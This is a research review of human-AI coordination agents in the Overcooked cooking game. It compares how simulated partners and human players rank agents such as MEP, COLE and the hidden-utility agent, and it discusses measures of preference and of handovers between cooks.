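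*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence for a full ranking. It ranked the same five agents when paired with people, a human proxy and a set of self-play agents. One of the five was the hidden-utility agent, whose training partners pursue other goals besides points. A rank of 1 is best.

| Agent | Ring: people | Ring: proxy | Ring: self-play partners | Circuit: people | Circuit: proxy | Circuit: self-play partners |
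|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-utility | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| MEP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fictitious co-play | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Wang and colleagues summarize the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite orders. With five agents, it equals 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. In Coordination Ring, the correlation with people's ranking was 0.90 for the proxy and 0.70 for the self-play partners. In Counter Circuit, it was 0.60 for the proxy and 0.10 for the self-play partners. The proxy matched people's ranking better in both kitchens, but with only five agents, a random order would reach 0.60 or more about one time in six.

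Much of the agreement also comes from the self-play agent, which was last in every column. Almost any unfamiliar partner, human or not, will reveal such an agent's weakness. Without that agent, the proxy's correlation with people falls to 0.80 in Coordination Ring and 0.20 in Counter Circuit, and the self-play partners' correlation falls to 0.40 and −0.80. Of the remaining four agents in Counter Circuit, tests with the self-play partners ranked COLE first and the hidden-utility agent last, while tests with people ranked the hidden-utility agent first and COLE last. Any of these tests could have shown a researcher whether self-play was good enough. For choosing among the four better agents in Counter Circuit, however, the proxy was little help and the self-play partners were misleading.

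Wang and colleagues built their own test partners by rewarding artificial agents for particular events in the game as well as for soup, then selecting ones that call for different responses. They also changed the score to a fraction:

J(agent, partner) ÷ J(best response to that partner, partner)

Like the gold standard in the 2019 experiment, the denominator accounts for what a well-prepared agent could have achieved with the same partner. The test's results had a correlation with those from human participants of 0.90 in Coordination Ring and 1.00 in Counter Circuit. These correlations are high, but they are again based on five agents, and the hidden-utility agent had practised with partners made in a similar way to those in the test.

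### An agent that always went the same way

In these studies, rankings from tests with a proxy and with people differ most clearly for COLE and MEP in Coordination Ring, the tight loop where cooks block each other if they go in opposite directions. COLE scored higher with the proxy, but MEP did slightly better with people, in both points and ratings.

Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and kept the results of 130. Each played all five kitchens twice, once with COLE and once with one of four other agents chosen at random. The students knew the agents only by the colours of their hats. In the recordings, MEP always went anticlockwise round the ring. People quickly worked this out and adjusted their own route to fit, which the proxy could not do. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts with people.

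An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a rigid agent's team makes soup at a rate of eight per round when its partner moves in the same direction as the agent, and two per round when the partner moves in the opposite direction. A flexible agent's team makes six in either case. With a fixed proxy that goes each way half the time, the rigid agent's team averages five soups, so the rigid agent ranks lower. With a person who goes the opposite way for the first quarter of the round and then switches to the agent's direction, the rigid agent's team makes 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5 soups, so the rigid agent ranks higher. The ranking reverses because the person learns the agent's habit and stops getting in its way, which the fixed proxy never does.

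Li and colleagues call the favourable ratings of MEP a misconception, because its apparent teamwork came from a fixed strategy that was easy to adapt to. But teams with MEP also scored slightly more points, so the participants had good reason to like it in that kitchen. Predictability is useful to a partner who can learn, but it isn't always enough. The 2019 self-play agents also tended to stick to one direction in this kitchen, and people kept bumping into them. Across all five kitchens, people who tried both COLE and MEP preferred COLE, with a score of 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 means no preference.

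This explanation came from watching recordings after the result was known. Only about a quarter of the participants would have played with MEP, so the small lead may be partly chance. Comparing the first seconds of a round with the last would test the explanation directly. If people were adapting, MEP's disadvantage should appear mostly at the beginning.

### Fewer collisions, less soup

Jha and colleagues found a different kind of disagreement. In cross-play, their cross-environment agent scored higher than every rival, including E3T, a self-play agent that trains with a partly random copy of itself and tries to predict its partner's actions. Cross-play scores can be misleadingly high for a method whose separate runs all learn the same habit, so the researchers also paired agents from different methods. They then treated the choice of agent as a game in which successful types become more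 common. The population moved towards the cross-environment agent or a version of it with extra practice in the test kitchen.

E3T scored highest with people, above both versions of the cross-environment agent. Eighty participants, 40 in each of Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, played with the agents in random order. This result isn't perfectly comparable with the cross-play result, which was an average over five kitchens, while people played in only two. E3T had also trained in the kitchen where it played with people, and the basic cross-environment agent had not.

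Yet people rated the cross-environment agents higher, and the version with extra practice was rated significantly higher than E3T. The basic version also collided with people least. Jha and colleagues suggest that it got out of people's way even when this lowered the score, and went along with their plans even when those plans were poor. E3T may have focused more on making soup. If so, the agent that did best in cross-play was the one people liked working with, but not the one that helped them score most.

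Which agent helped more depends on what the person wanted. Someone trying to reach a target score would choose E3T, and someone who mainly wanted a pleasant session might not. Collision counts can help separate these cases. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a test that records collisions and has people report after each round how well they and the agent coordinated. None of these measures counts how often one cook's action made the other's possible.

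In Zhang and colleagues' study, by contrast, the same agent did best with people and in simulated tests. Each of the 73 participants played one round with each of six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The combined agent scored significantly higher than the others, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. It had also scored highest in cross-play and with the proxy, though it had never trained in the test kitchens. But the six agents didn't include E3T, which had upset the ranking in 2025, so the study doesn't show which of the two would help people score more.

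### Small leads and changing agents

A simulated test may correctly show that one method improves on another but exaggerate how large the improvement will be with people. In tests with the proxy, adding GAMMA to each set of simulated partners that Liang and colleagues tried gave scores at least as high, with the largest gains in the two hardest kitchens. With people in Counter Circuit, adding it to MEP raised the average only from 76 points to 81, a difference that was not significant (p = .64). In the other hard kitchen, Multi-Strategy Counter, where the cooks can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish, it raised the average from 64 to 88.

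The adversarially trained agent followed the same pattern. When paired with the proxy, it beat all four rivals in both kitchens. With people, it did 38% better than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter, but in Counter Circuit it had no significant lead over MEP, with or without GAMMA. Chaudhary and colleagues think the agents had nearly reached the maximum score in Counter Circuit, which is possible. However, in the earlier study by Liang and colleagues, a version of GAMMA that used human data did significantly better than MEP in that kitchen.

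The significant leads in the adversarial study may be less certain than they look. One p-value is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is too small to come from forty people who each play one round with an agent. The test probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The tie in Counter Circuit is more believable because even a test that exaggerates certainty showed no clear difference.

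Results with people also vary from kitchen to kitchen and from study to study. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, MEP beat the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit but lost to it in Multi-Strategy Counter. The studies contradict one another even about Counter Circuit:

- Li and colleagues found that COLE did best with people, and Wang and colleagues ranked it fourth of five.
- Wang and colleagues ranked fictitious co-play above MEP, but in Liang and colleagues' study it scored 26 to MEP's 76.
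- Strouse and colleagues found fictitious co-play at least as good as the clone-trained agent in every kitchen, while Liang and colleagues found it less than half as good in this one.

One likely reason is that the same name covers different agents. Strouse and colleagues used 32 self-play agents to make their co-play partners, and Liang and colleagues used eight. Li and colleagues trained MEP with a population of five. The proxies also differ. COLE ranked ahead of MEP in Coordination Ring with Li and colleagues' proxy, but MEP ranked first and COLE fourth with Wang and colleagues' proxy. To check whether a proxy predicts human results, researchers have to test the same trained agents with both the proxy and people. Comparing one group's proxy scores with another group's human scores is weak evidence, even if the agents have the same names.

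### Half-trained agents and beginners

Fictitious co-play uses half-trained agents to represent people of middling skill and untrained ones to represent beginners. One objection is that these agents make different mistakes from the people they represent. An untrained network acts at random, and a half-trained one might fill pots efficiently but seldom deliver the soup because it hasn't yet learned to. A person who has read the instructions knows the whole recipe from the start, but may be slow with the keys or stop to think. Strouse and colleagues observed that people spent little of their time moving. An untrained agent may also make little progress, but it won't stop to think and then carry out a plan, as a person might.

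Half-trained partners can still be useful for training despite this objection. Removing them made the co-play agent much worse with both people and the proxy, so practice with incompetent partners evidently taught it something that carried over. There is also weak evidence that half-trained partners resemble inexperienced people. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from their agent's internal state whether its artificial partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training. When they applied it to rounds with people, the players it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. However, the classifier may have detected little more than speed.

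Liang and colleagues' results fit the objection better. Their co-play agent had practised with partners at all three stages but did poorly with people, who complained that it was inconsistent and got in the way. The researchers suspect that people often did things unlike anything the agent had met in training. The agent may have done poorly because it trained with a smaller set of partners than the original method used, so this isn't a clean test of that method.

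The objection is more serious for testing. A test partner has to cause trouble for the same reasons that people do, and about as often, whereas a training partner only has to teach the agent something useful. Otherwise, the test may reward an agent for coping with mistakes that people rarely make. The lead that Strouse and colleagues' agent had with people is much better evidence than its large lead with random partners, which they acknowledge was unsurprising because the agent had trained with partners of that kind.

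The test partner's skill can also change the ranking. Li and colleagues tried a version of COLE that practised only with difficult partners and never with a copy of itself. In Forced Coordination, it scored slightly higher with the proxy than the standard version did, but it averaged only 46 points with other trained agents, compared with 86 for the standard version. In another kitchen, it blocked a skilled partner for about 11 seconds because both were trying to get the same plate. Wang and colleagues found more generally that agents fell further short of the best possible response when their partners were experts.

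Testing with a proxy that plays like a hesitant beginner would not reveal this weakness, and many human studies might not reveal it either. Of the 130 participants in Li and colleagues' study, 70 had never played Overcooked and only seven considered themselves experts.

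## When the person prefers another strategy: the hidden-utility experiments

The simulated partners in those studies vary in skill and habits, but nearly all try to earn as many points as they can. People don't always do this, because they may find one recipe more fun to cook than another or dislike onions. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent can help a person who isn't playing for the maximum score. They built the hidden-utility agent, which later did best with people in Wang and colleagues' Counter Circuit ranking.

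### Onions in the tomato soup

The main example takes place in Distant Tomato, a kitchen where players can also make soup from three tomatoes. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps instead of 20 and earns the same 20 points as onion soup. But the tomatoes are far enough away that the extra walking outweighs the faster cooking, so making only onion soup scores highest. A soup with both ingredients earns nothing.

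Yu and colleagues trained a pool of partners for fictitious co-play in this kitchen, and all of them learned to make onion soup. The agent trained with them learned to make it too. When a person put tomatoes in a pot, the agent added onions and ruined the soup. A larger pool of the same kind would probably not have solved the problem, since training would have pushed every partner toward the same fastest way to score points.

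### Partners with hidden rewards

To produce partners with other aims, the researchers gave each one a private reward, a weighted sum of events in the game:

hidden reward = w₁ × event₁ + w₂ × event₂ + … + wₘ × eventₘ

Each event, such as picking up an onion, putting a tomato in a pot or delivering a soup, counts as 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise. Its weight is what the partner gains or loses when it happens. The game's own points are also included, with a weight of 0 or 1. A program drew the weights at random from short lists of values. A partner that gains 20 for each tomato it picks up and loses 5 for each onion will fetch tomatoes even though onion soup is quicker.

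Each of these partners learned alongside a second agent that was rewarded only for the game's points. The researchers trained 36 partners this way and kept 18, because different weights often lead to the same behaviour. To choose the 18, they counted how often each kind of event happened when each partner played. They started with a random partner and repeatedly added the one whose event counts differed most from those of the partners already chosen. They then added 18 partners from maximum entropy training (MEP), which are trained to score points.

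Finally, one agent practised with partners picked at random from these 36. Its network keeps a memory of the round, so it can infer from a partner's actions what the partner is trying to do. When the researchers left the near-duplicates in, the agent's score with a human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from 107 to 84.

In training, the final agent earns the game's points and some bonuses for useful steps, such as picking up a finished soup, but nothing for satisfying its partner's hidden reward. Once the partner has put two tomatoes in the pot, the agent has a reason to add a third, because the finished soup will earn 20 points. This training therefore teaches an agent to go along with a preference only when doing so increases its own reward. If a person simply enjoyed laying out dishes on the counters, the agent would learn to cook around them rather than fetch more dishes.

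### What the theorem covers

Yu and colleagues also prove that hidden rewards can represent any fixed way of playing. For any policy that depends only on the current state of the game, there is a hidden reward that makes this policy the player's best choice beside a partner who plays for points. The proof works backwards from the behaviour, constructing a reward that favours the actions the player takes more often. It follows that some mixture of hidden rewards can imitate any population of such players as closely as one likes. An agent that does as well as possible with this mixture satisfies

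average score with the real players ≥ best possible average score − ε

where ε is any margin above zero, however small.

The theorem shows that a suitable mixture exists, but not that the experiments found one. The proof allows a separate reward for every action in every state, while the experiments used six to eleven weights. Random weights on a few events may miss much of what real players do.

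The theorem also assumes that people are consistent and don't adapt. It doesn't cover a person who starts with tomatoes, sees two soups ruined and switches to onions, because that person's choices depend on what happened earlier. People did adapt in the experiments that *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* describes, where scores for pairs of people rose over the session as they developed shared strategies.

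Studying this kind of adaptation requires repeated rounds with the same agent. *CooT* (2025) reports a study in which 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each of four agents in Coordination Ring. One agent used the earlier rounds to adjust to its partner. Participants often noticed it improving, and half chose it as their favourite.

### Cloned and scripted partners

In tests with the behaviour-cloned proxies from 2019, the hidden-utility agent had little or no advantage. It scored slightly higher than its rivals in Asymmetric Advantages, matched the best of them in Coordination Ring, and scored slightly below MEP in Counter Circuit. The proxies were trained on recordings of players in kitchens with only onions, so even a perfect imitation of those players could not have shown a preference for tomatoes.

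Yu and colleagues therefore scripted partners by hand, each with one fixed preference. One always put tomatoes in pots, and another did that half the time and tried to deliver soup the other half. Others kept leaving onions or dishes on the counters. When a scripted partner could not do its preferred task, it walked to a random empty tile. The table gives average team scores for some of these tests.

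| Kitchen | Scripted partner | With co-play agent | With MEP agent | With hidden-utility agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 16 | 20 | 278 |
| Distant Tomato | Tomatoes half the time, deliveries half the time | 178 | 180 | 235 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 283 | 226 | 318 |
| Many Orders | Tomatoes half the time, deliveries half the time | 329 | 328 | 325 |
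| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 64 | 89 | 108 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 109 | 124 | 121 |

The gap in the top row is very large, but that partner is extreme because it never switches away from tomatoes, however many soups the agent ruins. The gap was much smaller when the partner spent half its time on deliveries. The researchers checked that the scripts behaved differently from the partners in the training pool, so the agent wasn't repeating a memorized routine. Still, it was the only agent in the comparison that had trained with partners that favoured tomatoes.

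The agents in Distant Tomato also received extra rewards during the final stage of training. An agent earned 10 for picking up a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and had room for more, provided its partner wasn't already carrying one. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These rewards train an agent to finish a partner's tomato soup without starting its own. The paper describes them as part of training for all the methods, but an agent whose partners cook only onions will seldom get to earn the bonus. The result is good evidence for combining varied partners with these rewards, but it is less clear whether varied partners and the game's points alone would have been enough.

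### Sixty volunteers

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. More than 90% had never played Overcooked. The agents paused for seven timesteps before every move, because people in earlier trials had disliked working with a much faster partner and could contribute little.

The experiment had two phases. In the free-play phase, participants explored how four agents behaved, with no time limit or target, and then ranked them by how much they helped. In the scoring phase, each participant played six rounds with each agent and tried to earn as many points as possible. The fourth agent, which is not in the table, had trained with partners that were rewarded for differing from one another over whole rounds.

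In the free-play rankings, participants preferred the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP first. The preference score was the share of people who ranked one agent above another, minus the share who ranked them the other way round. With 12 people in a kitchen, one person reversing a ranking changes the score by about 17 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

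In the scoring phase, the hidden-utility agent's teams did best in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit they averaged 157 points, about one soup more than MEP's 136. In Many Orders, which has three pots and three recipes, they averaged 382, and no other agent's teams averaged more than 324. Scores were close in Coordination Ring and Asymmetric Advantages.

In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the hidden-utility agent had the lowest average score of the four agents. The differences were less than one soup and scores varied widely between rounds, so this isn't evidence that the agent was worse. Judged by team score alone, practising with tomato lovers would seem to have achieved nothing, but participants commonly agreed that this agent was the best partner in that kitchen.

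### Useful and harmful actions

Yu and colleagues also counted what the agents did when a pot was already partly full of tomatoes. Adding a tomato is then useful, and adding an onion is harmful.

| Distant Tomato, scoring phase | Co-play | MEP | Varied-rounds agent | Hidden-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average team score | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Average score when people preferred onions | 344 | 325 | 335 | 340 |
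| Harmful: wrong ingredient added | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Useful: tomato added | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

The other three agents never added a tomato to a pot of tomatoes, so everything they put in such a pot was wrong. For the hidden-utility agent, the share of wrong additions was 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 1.41), or about one in eight. This share is more informative than the raw count of mistakes, because a person who gives up on tomatoes after the first ruined soup leaves the agent few chances to ruin another. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* makes a similar correction by dividing the number of collisions between the cooks by the number of soups delivered.

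The difference would have been very hard to detect in the team score. If the counts are averages per round, the co-play agent made 0.16 more harmful additions per round than the hidden-utility agent. At 20 points a soup, that lowers the score by about 3 points, while the scores had standard deviations of roughly 60 to 80.

An agent that helps with tomatoes may lower the score. The hidden-utility agent's teams averaged 340 points when people preferred onions but 319 overall, so they scored lower in the other rounds. Perhaps people who wanted to make the slower soup could now do so, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't break those rounds down by what people were cooking. These counts also come from the phase in which people were trying to score, when many of them would have ignored a preference for tomatoes. Counts from free play would have been a better test.

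Deciding which actions are harmful requires a standard. In the event list for training, a placement is "catastrophic" if the pot could still have earned points before it and can earn none afterwards. An onion added to a pot of tomatoes meets this definition. An onion added to an empty pot that the person was about to fill with tomatoes also sets back the person's plan, but it would count as optimal under the same list rather than catastrophic.

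In Many Orders, the event counts help explain the score. The hidden-utility agent took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle pot, while none of the other agents averaged more than about two. Participants said the other agents ignored this pot even when a person tried to use it.

### Which score to use

Suppose a player wants to make tomato soup. The player tries first alone, then with an agent that cooks only onions, and then with an agent that follows the player's lead.

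| | Tomato soups | Onion soups | Game points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 5 | 0 | 100 |
| With the onion agent | 2 | 12 | 280 |
| With the adaptive agent | 8 | 4 | 240 |

Measured by the game's points, both agents help, and the onion agent helps more. But if the player cares only about tomato soup, the team makes three more tomato soups with the adaptive agent than the player would alone, and three fewer with the onion agent.

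Most people would fall somewhere between these extremes. Let v be the value of an onion soup to the player when a tomato soup is worth 1:

person's score = tomato soups + v × onion soups

If a person values an onion soup at v times a tomato soup, the team with the onion agent gets 2 + 12v and the team with the adaptive agent gets 8 + 4v. These are equal at v = 0.75, so the onion agent is the better partner only for someone who values an onion soup at more than three-quarters of a tomato soup. Below v = 0.25, the onion agent is worse than no partner.

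The game's points are the right measure if the soups are for customers who don't care what is in them. If the agent is meant to help the person do what they want, the person's score is the right measure. Reporting both lets readers see how much pursuing one aim sets back the other. Researchers should ask about v before the round. If they infer it afterwards from what the person cooked, someone who gave up on tomatoes because the agent kept ruining them will appear to prefer onions.

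People's aims can also change during the work. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues for judging AI assistance at work by the outcomes that matter to workers, including learning and well-being, as well as by output and time saved. It adds that finding a more important goal can be a good result even if the person completes less. A value of v that researchers fix at the start would not reflect such a change.

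### Varied test partners and written tests

The test partners that Wang and colleagues built for ZSC-Eval also have private rewards. Each reward gives weight to at most three events and always includes some of the game's points, so that the partner doesn't sabotage the work. The researchers generated up to 194 candidate partners for each kitchen and threw out any that could not deliver a single soup even when paired with the agent trained to suit them. From the rest, they selected up to 30 that called for different responses, including some earlier, less skilled copies.

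Across nine kitchens and three sizes of training pool, the hidden-utility agent came first of seven agents in 13 of the 27 comparisons, MEP came first in eight, and the self-play agent came last in 22. The agents differed little in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages. Adding recipes to a kitchen made the differences larger.

ZSC-Eval is a broader test than a human proxy, but it still measures how many of the game's points an agent earns beside a partner with preferences, not how well those preferences are satisfied. The 145 people whose results it matched were playing for points too. They were told to score as high as possible and could earn a bonus for reaching 160. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that people have to choose the events by hand, and that no list is likely to cover everything a real partner might care about.

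The small tests that Knott and colleagues wrote in 2021 are more direct. The researchers thought up awkward cases, turned each into several starting positions, and watched and played with trained agents to find more. An agent passes if it does the right thing within a time limit. Some tests concern the state of the kitchen, such as an unusual number of objects on the counters. Others concern the partner. For example, if both cooks are carrying the same kind of object and the partner is closer to using it, the agent should put its own down. Some of the partner tests also require memory, for example to notice that the partner is acting at random.

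None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests. A planner with hand-written rules passed 86% of the kitchen tests and 95% of the partner tests, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

However, Knott and colleagues left out cases in which the right action depends on what the partner prefers. For example, when a pot needs one more onion, the soup will need a dish and the partner is empty-handed, the agent could sensibly fetch the onion or the dish. They suggested that a future test might accept any of several reasonable actions. Part of the tomato problem would fit their existing format, because once two tomatoes are in the pot, adding an onion is wrong whatever anyone prefers. When the pot is empty, a test has to specify what the person wants.

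### Letting people choose

The most direct way to find out is to let participants decide. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) built an Overcooked agent that also trained with random weights on events, but it receives its own weights as an input, so a person can set them. Participants could encourage, discourage or leave neutral two jobs: putting onions in pots and delivering dishes.

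In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with a partner they could control, three with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings they could not see. They then chose a partner for a final round. They earned a bonus for every dish, so they had a reason to care about points.

At equal scores, people rated the partner whose settings they controlled as more effective and more enjoyable than the one whose settings were hidden, by about 1.5 steps on a 21-step scale. One extra soup raised these ratings by about 1.2 steps, slightly less than control did. People were also most likely to choose the partner they controlled for the final round. It had a smaller advantage over the partner whose settings they could see but not change. People found those two partners equally predictable, so predictability alone doesn't explain this advantage.

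In three of the five kitchens, participants tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value predictability over points. Alternatively, people may not have known which settings scored best after three rounds with nine combinations to choose from.

*Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Karny and colleagues, 2025) used a different game, in which a person and an agent caught moving targets for a shared score and each chose which targets to chase. One agent ignored the person's choices. When there were few targets, its teams had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of its pairings with other agents. Another agent's teams scored almost as well, and people chose that agent 65% of the time.

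Mayer and colleagues counted "steals", in which the agent caught a target that the person was already chasing. When targets were scarce, the number of steals helped to predict which agent people would choose, while the individual scores of the person and the agent did not. A target is worth the same to the team whoever catches it, so the team score does not reflect the agent's interference with what the person was trying to do.

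## Counting who helps whom in Overcooked

The team score can miss help as well as interference. If a cook puts an onion on the counter so that a partner doesn't have to fetch one, the soup earns the same 20 points as it would if the partner had fetched the onion. To count this kind of help, Biswas and colleagues use a measure called constructive interdependence, the number of times in a round that one partner's action makes the other's possible and the result contributes to the completed goal.

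### One onion, from counter to soup

The measure builds on STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. It describes an action by what must be true beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. Leaving out details such as whether the counter is free, a handover looks like this:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person puts down onion | Person is holding the onion | Onion is on the counter | Person is holding the onion |
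| Agent picks up onion | Onion is on the counter | Agent is holding the onion | Onion is on the counter |

A program searches the recording of a round for two actions by different players, a giver and a receiver, such that

what the giver's action makes true ⊆ what the receiver's action requires

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. Here the person's action puts the onion on the counter, and the agent could not have picked it up otherwise.

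Suppose the person puts an onion on the central table in Counter Circuit at timestep 40. The agent picks it up from the far side at timestep 46 and drops it into a pot at timestep 50. Two more onions go in, the soup cooks, and one of the players serves it at timestep 90. The program runs after the round, so it can check where the onion ended up. It counts the handover only if the onion became part of a soup that the team delivered before time ran out. The person must also not have gotten the onion back raw, and the agent must not have held it raw before the handover. This onion meets all these conditions, so the program adds one to the count.

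The rule against going back and forth can exclude real help. Biswas and colleagues give the example of a simulated rescue in which a nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free up space, then later takes it back and uses it to treat a victim. Under the basic rule, this counts as a useless loop. They suggest giving the kit a different label when someone passes it temporarily, so that it no longer counts as coming back in the same state. This would work, but someone has to decide which transfers were useful before the program can count them.

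### Tasks that need two cooks

In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) proved that determining whether a task requires cooperation is computationally intractable in general. They also looked for conditions that can make cooperation necessary, whether agents have the same abilities or different ones, and showed that a single agent can solve the task when none of these conditions hold.

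In Overcooked, the map usually determines whether partners have to cooperate. Forced Coordination requires cooperation, while in Counter Circuit it is optional. Biswas and colleagues used these two maps to test whether a high score means that partners relied on each other.

Thirty-six university students took part, five in a pilot and the other 31 in the final study. Nearly two-thirds of the 36 had never played Overcooked. Each participant played 16 one-minute rounds with four types of agent (COLE, MEP, fictitious co-play and hidden-utility), all trained mainly to score points with simulated partners.

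The table gives average results with people for three of these types. It leaves out MEP because some of MEP's figures differ between the paper's text and its tables. The "per soup" columns show constructive handovers divided by the number of soups, counting every 20 points as one soup.

| Agent | Optional: team score | Optional: handovers | Optional: per soup | Required: team score | Required: handovers | Required: per soup |
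|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 4.0 |
| Hidden-utility | 41.1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.1 | 4.0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.1 | 4.0 |

The correlation between team score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 in Forced Coordination but only 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where differences in one account for about 4% of the variation in the other. Biswas and colleagues conclude that team score is a reliable sign of cooperation only when the task requires it.

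The first half of that conclusion is true almost by definition. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs four handovers across the counter, three for onions and one for a dish, and the averages in the table are almost exactly four per soup. Counting handovers there is mostly another way of counting soups. The count also seems to miss some handovers. Two copies of COLE earned 200 points in this kitchen by delivering ten soups, which takes 40 handovers, but the reported average was about 30.

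The Counter Circuit result is more informative because partners there could choose whether to rely on each other. COLE's teams made the most handovers per round, but they also made the most soup. They made the fewest handovers per soup, while the low-scoring co-play teams made the most. A raw count can therefore make a team look more cooperative just because it got more done.

The simulated tests alone would have given a misleading picture of these agents. When paired with a human proxy in Counter Circuit, COLE made about 1.5 handovers per soup, the most of the three agents, but with people it made the fewest. The hidden-utility agent outscored COLE 160 to 100 with the proxy, but COLE outscored it 76 to 41 with people. In self-play, both agents scored 120, so the scores did not show that the COLE pair averaged 10.2 constructive handovers and the hidden-utility pair only 1.8.

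### Onions left on the counter

Biswas and colleagues also counted openings, meaning actions that the partner could have followed up on, such as putting an onion on a counter. In Counter Circuit, the agents ignored between 70% (COLE) and 98% (fictitious co-play) of the openings people gave them.

However, some openings were not offers. Someone may put an onion down to free their hands for a dish, or because the pot has since filled up. The Forced Coordination kitchen gives a rough idea of how much this matters. An agent on the pot side can get onions only from its partner, so it has a strong reason to take them, yet agents still left 37% to 41% of people's openings unused. Some of those onions were probably surplus, or arrived too late in the round to become soup. The gap between the two kitchens is therefore better evidence that agents ignored people's offers than the 70% to 98% on its own.

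A test with a scripted partner removes the doubt about intentions. In Counter Circuit, the scripted partner put onions on the central table, and the agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. COLE ignored 89% of the opportunities, averaged 0.6 constructive handovers compared with 4.4 under full cooperation, and scored 36 points. The co-play and hidden-utility agents took none of the onions and scored zero.

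The zeros may depend on the details of the script, though. The hidden-utility agent scored well in the same kitchen with Yu and colleagues' onion-leaving script. That scripted partner may have kept out of the agent's way by walking off when it had nothing to do.

Training agents to score points can easily produce agents that ignore such offers. Early in training, putting an onion on the table earns no points unless the partner already picks onions up from there, and the partner has no reason to learn this unless someone puts onions there. Carrying an onion all the way to the pot works whatever the partner does. Two agents that learn together therefore tend to learn to cook alone first, and may never find out whether passing is faster.

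Participants rated their partners higher than the handover counts might suggest. In Counter Circuit, the statement that the partner responded to their attempts to work together received an average rating of 3.33 out of 5, significantly above the neutral 3. Biswas and colleagues take this as a reason not to rely on ratings alone. But participants may have been responding to behavior that the measure leaves out, such as an agent stepping aside or starting on the other pot. The reported tests compare the ratings with the neutral midpoint and between kitchens, but not with the interdependence counts, so they can't show whether people noticed more cooperation in rounds with more handovers.

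### When working apart is faster

Low interdependence shows that the partners worked separately. Whether this made the AI unhelpful depends on how well the pair could have done by working together.

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between carrying onions and passing them over the counter. An agent that carries its own onions can reach a moderate score with any partner but never a top one. Passing them saves the long walk but fails if the partner doesn't join in.

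Even when both partners join in, passing is not always faster. Suppose a cook working alone needs 16 timesteps to fetch an onion, put it in the pot and go back for another. Two cooks working separately then add one onion every 8 timesteps between them. If they pass onions instead, the first cook might put one on the table every 6 timesteps, while the second needs 10 to pick it up, put it in the pot and return. The pair can go no faster than its slower member, so it adds one onion every 10 timesteps, which is worse than working apart. In general, for two equally fast cooks, passing wins only if

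time for the slower half of the relay < ½ × time for the whole trip alone

In this example, the slower half would have to take fewer than 8 timesteps. A beginner paired with a fast agent may do even better by working separately, because in a relay the agent has to wait for the beginner.

The best human-agent team that Biswas and colleagues report in Counter Circuit, which paired people with COLE, scored 120 points (six soups) and made 3.8 constructive handovers. Six soups need 18 onions and six dishes, so the partners passed each other only about one item in six. The team might have scored higher with more passing, but it did not need much to beat the others.

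The study did not compare the human-agent teams with people playing alone or with pairs of people. Both comparisons would help to settle whether the agents were poor partners. Comparing with people playing alone would show whether the agent added anything. Comparing with pairs of people would show whether human partners also ignore most of the onions that they leave for each other in Counter Circuit, in which case the agents' behaviour is normal for that kitchen. If people usually take the onions and score more as a result, the agents are missing an opportunity.

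Openings that the agent ignores can matter even when the score is fine. A person who brings an onion to the table for the agent and has to come back for it has wasted a trip, and may stop offering. The share of openings the agent ignores is therefore a better measure of help than the total number of handovers, provided researchers can tell offers from onions that someone merely put down.

### Rewarding handovers

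Biswas and colleagues also tried adding the measure to the training reward:

modified reward = task reward + 0.3 × constructive interdependence

They trained agents with three of the four methods, leaving out COLE, for 5 million timesteps each. Constructive interdependence rose steadily with the modified reward and stayed nearly flat without it, while the task reward ended up about the same. So agents can learn to hand things over more often without losing points, though they made no clear gain in points either. The published results are training curves without human partners, so they don't show that a person would get more help from the retrained agents.

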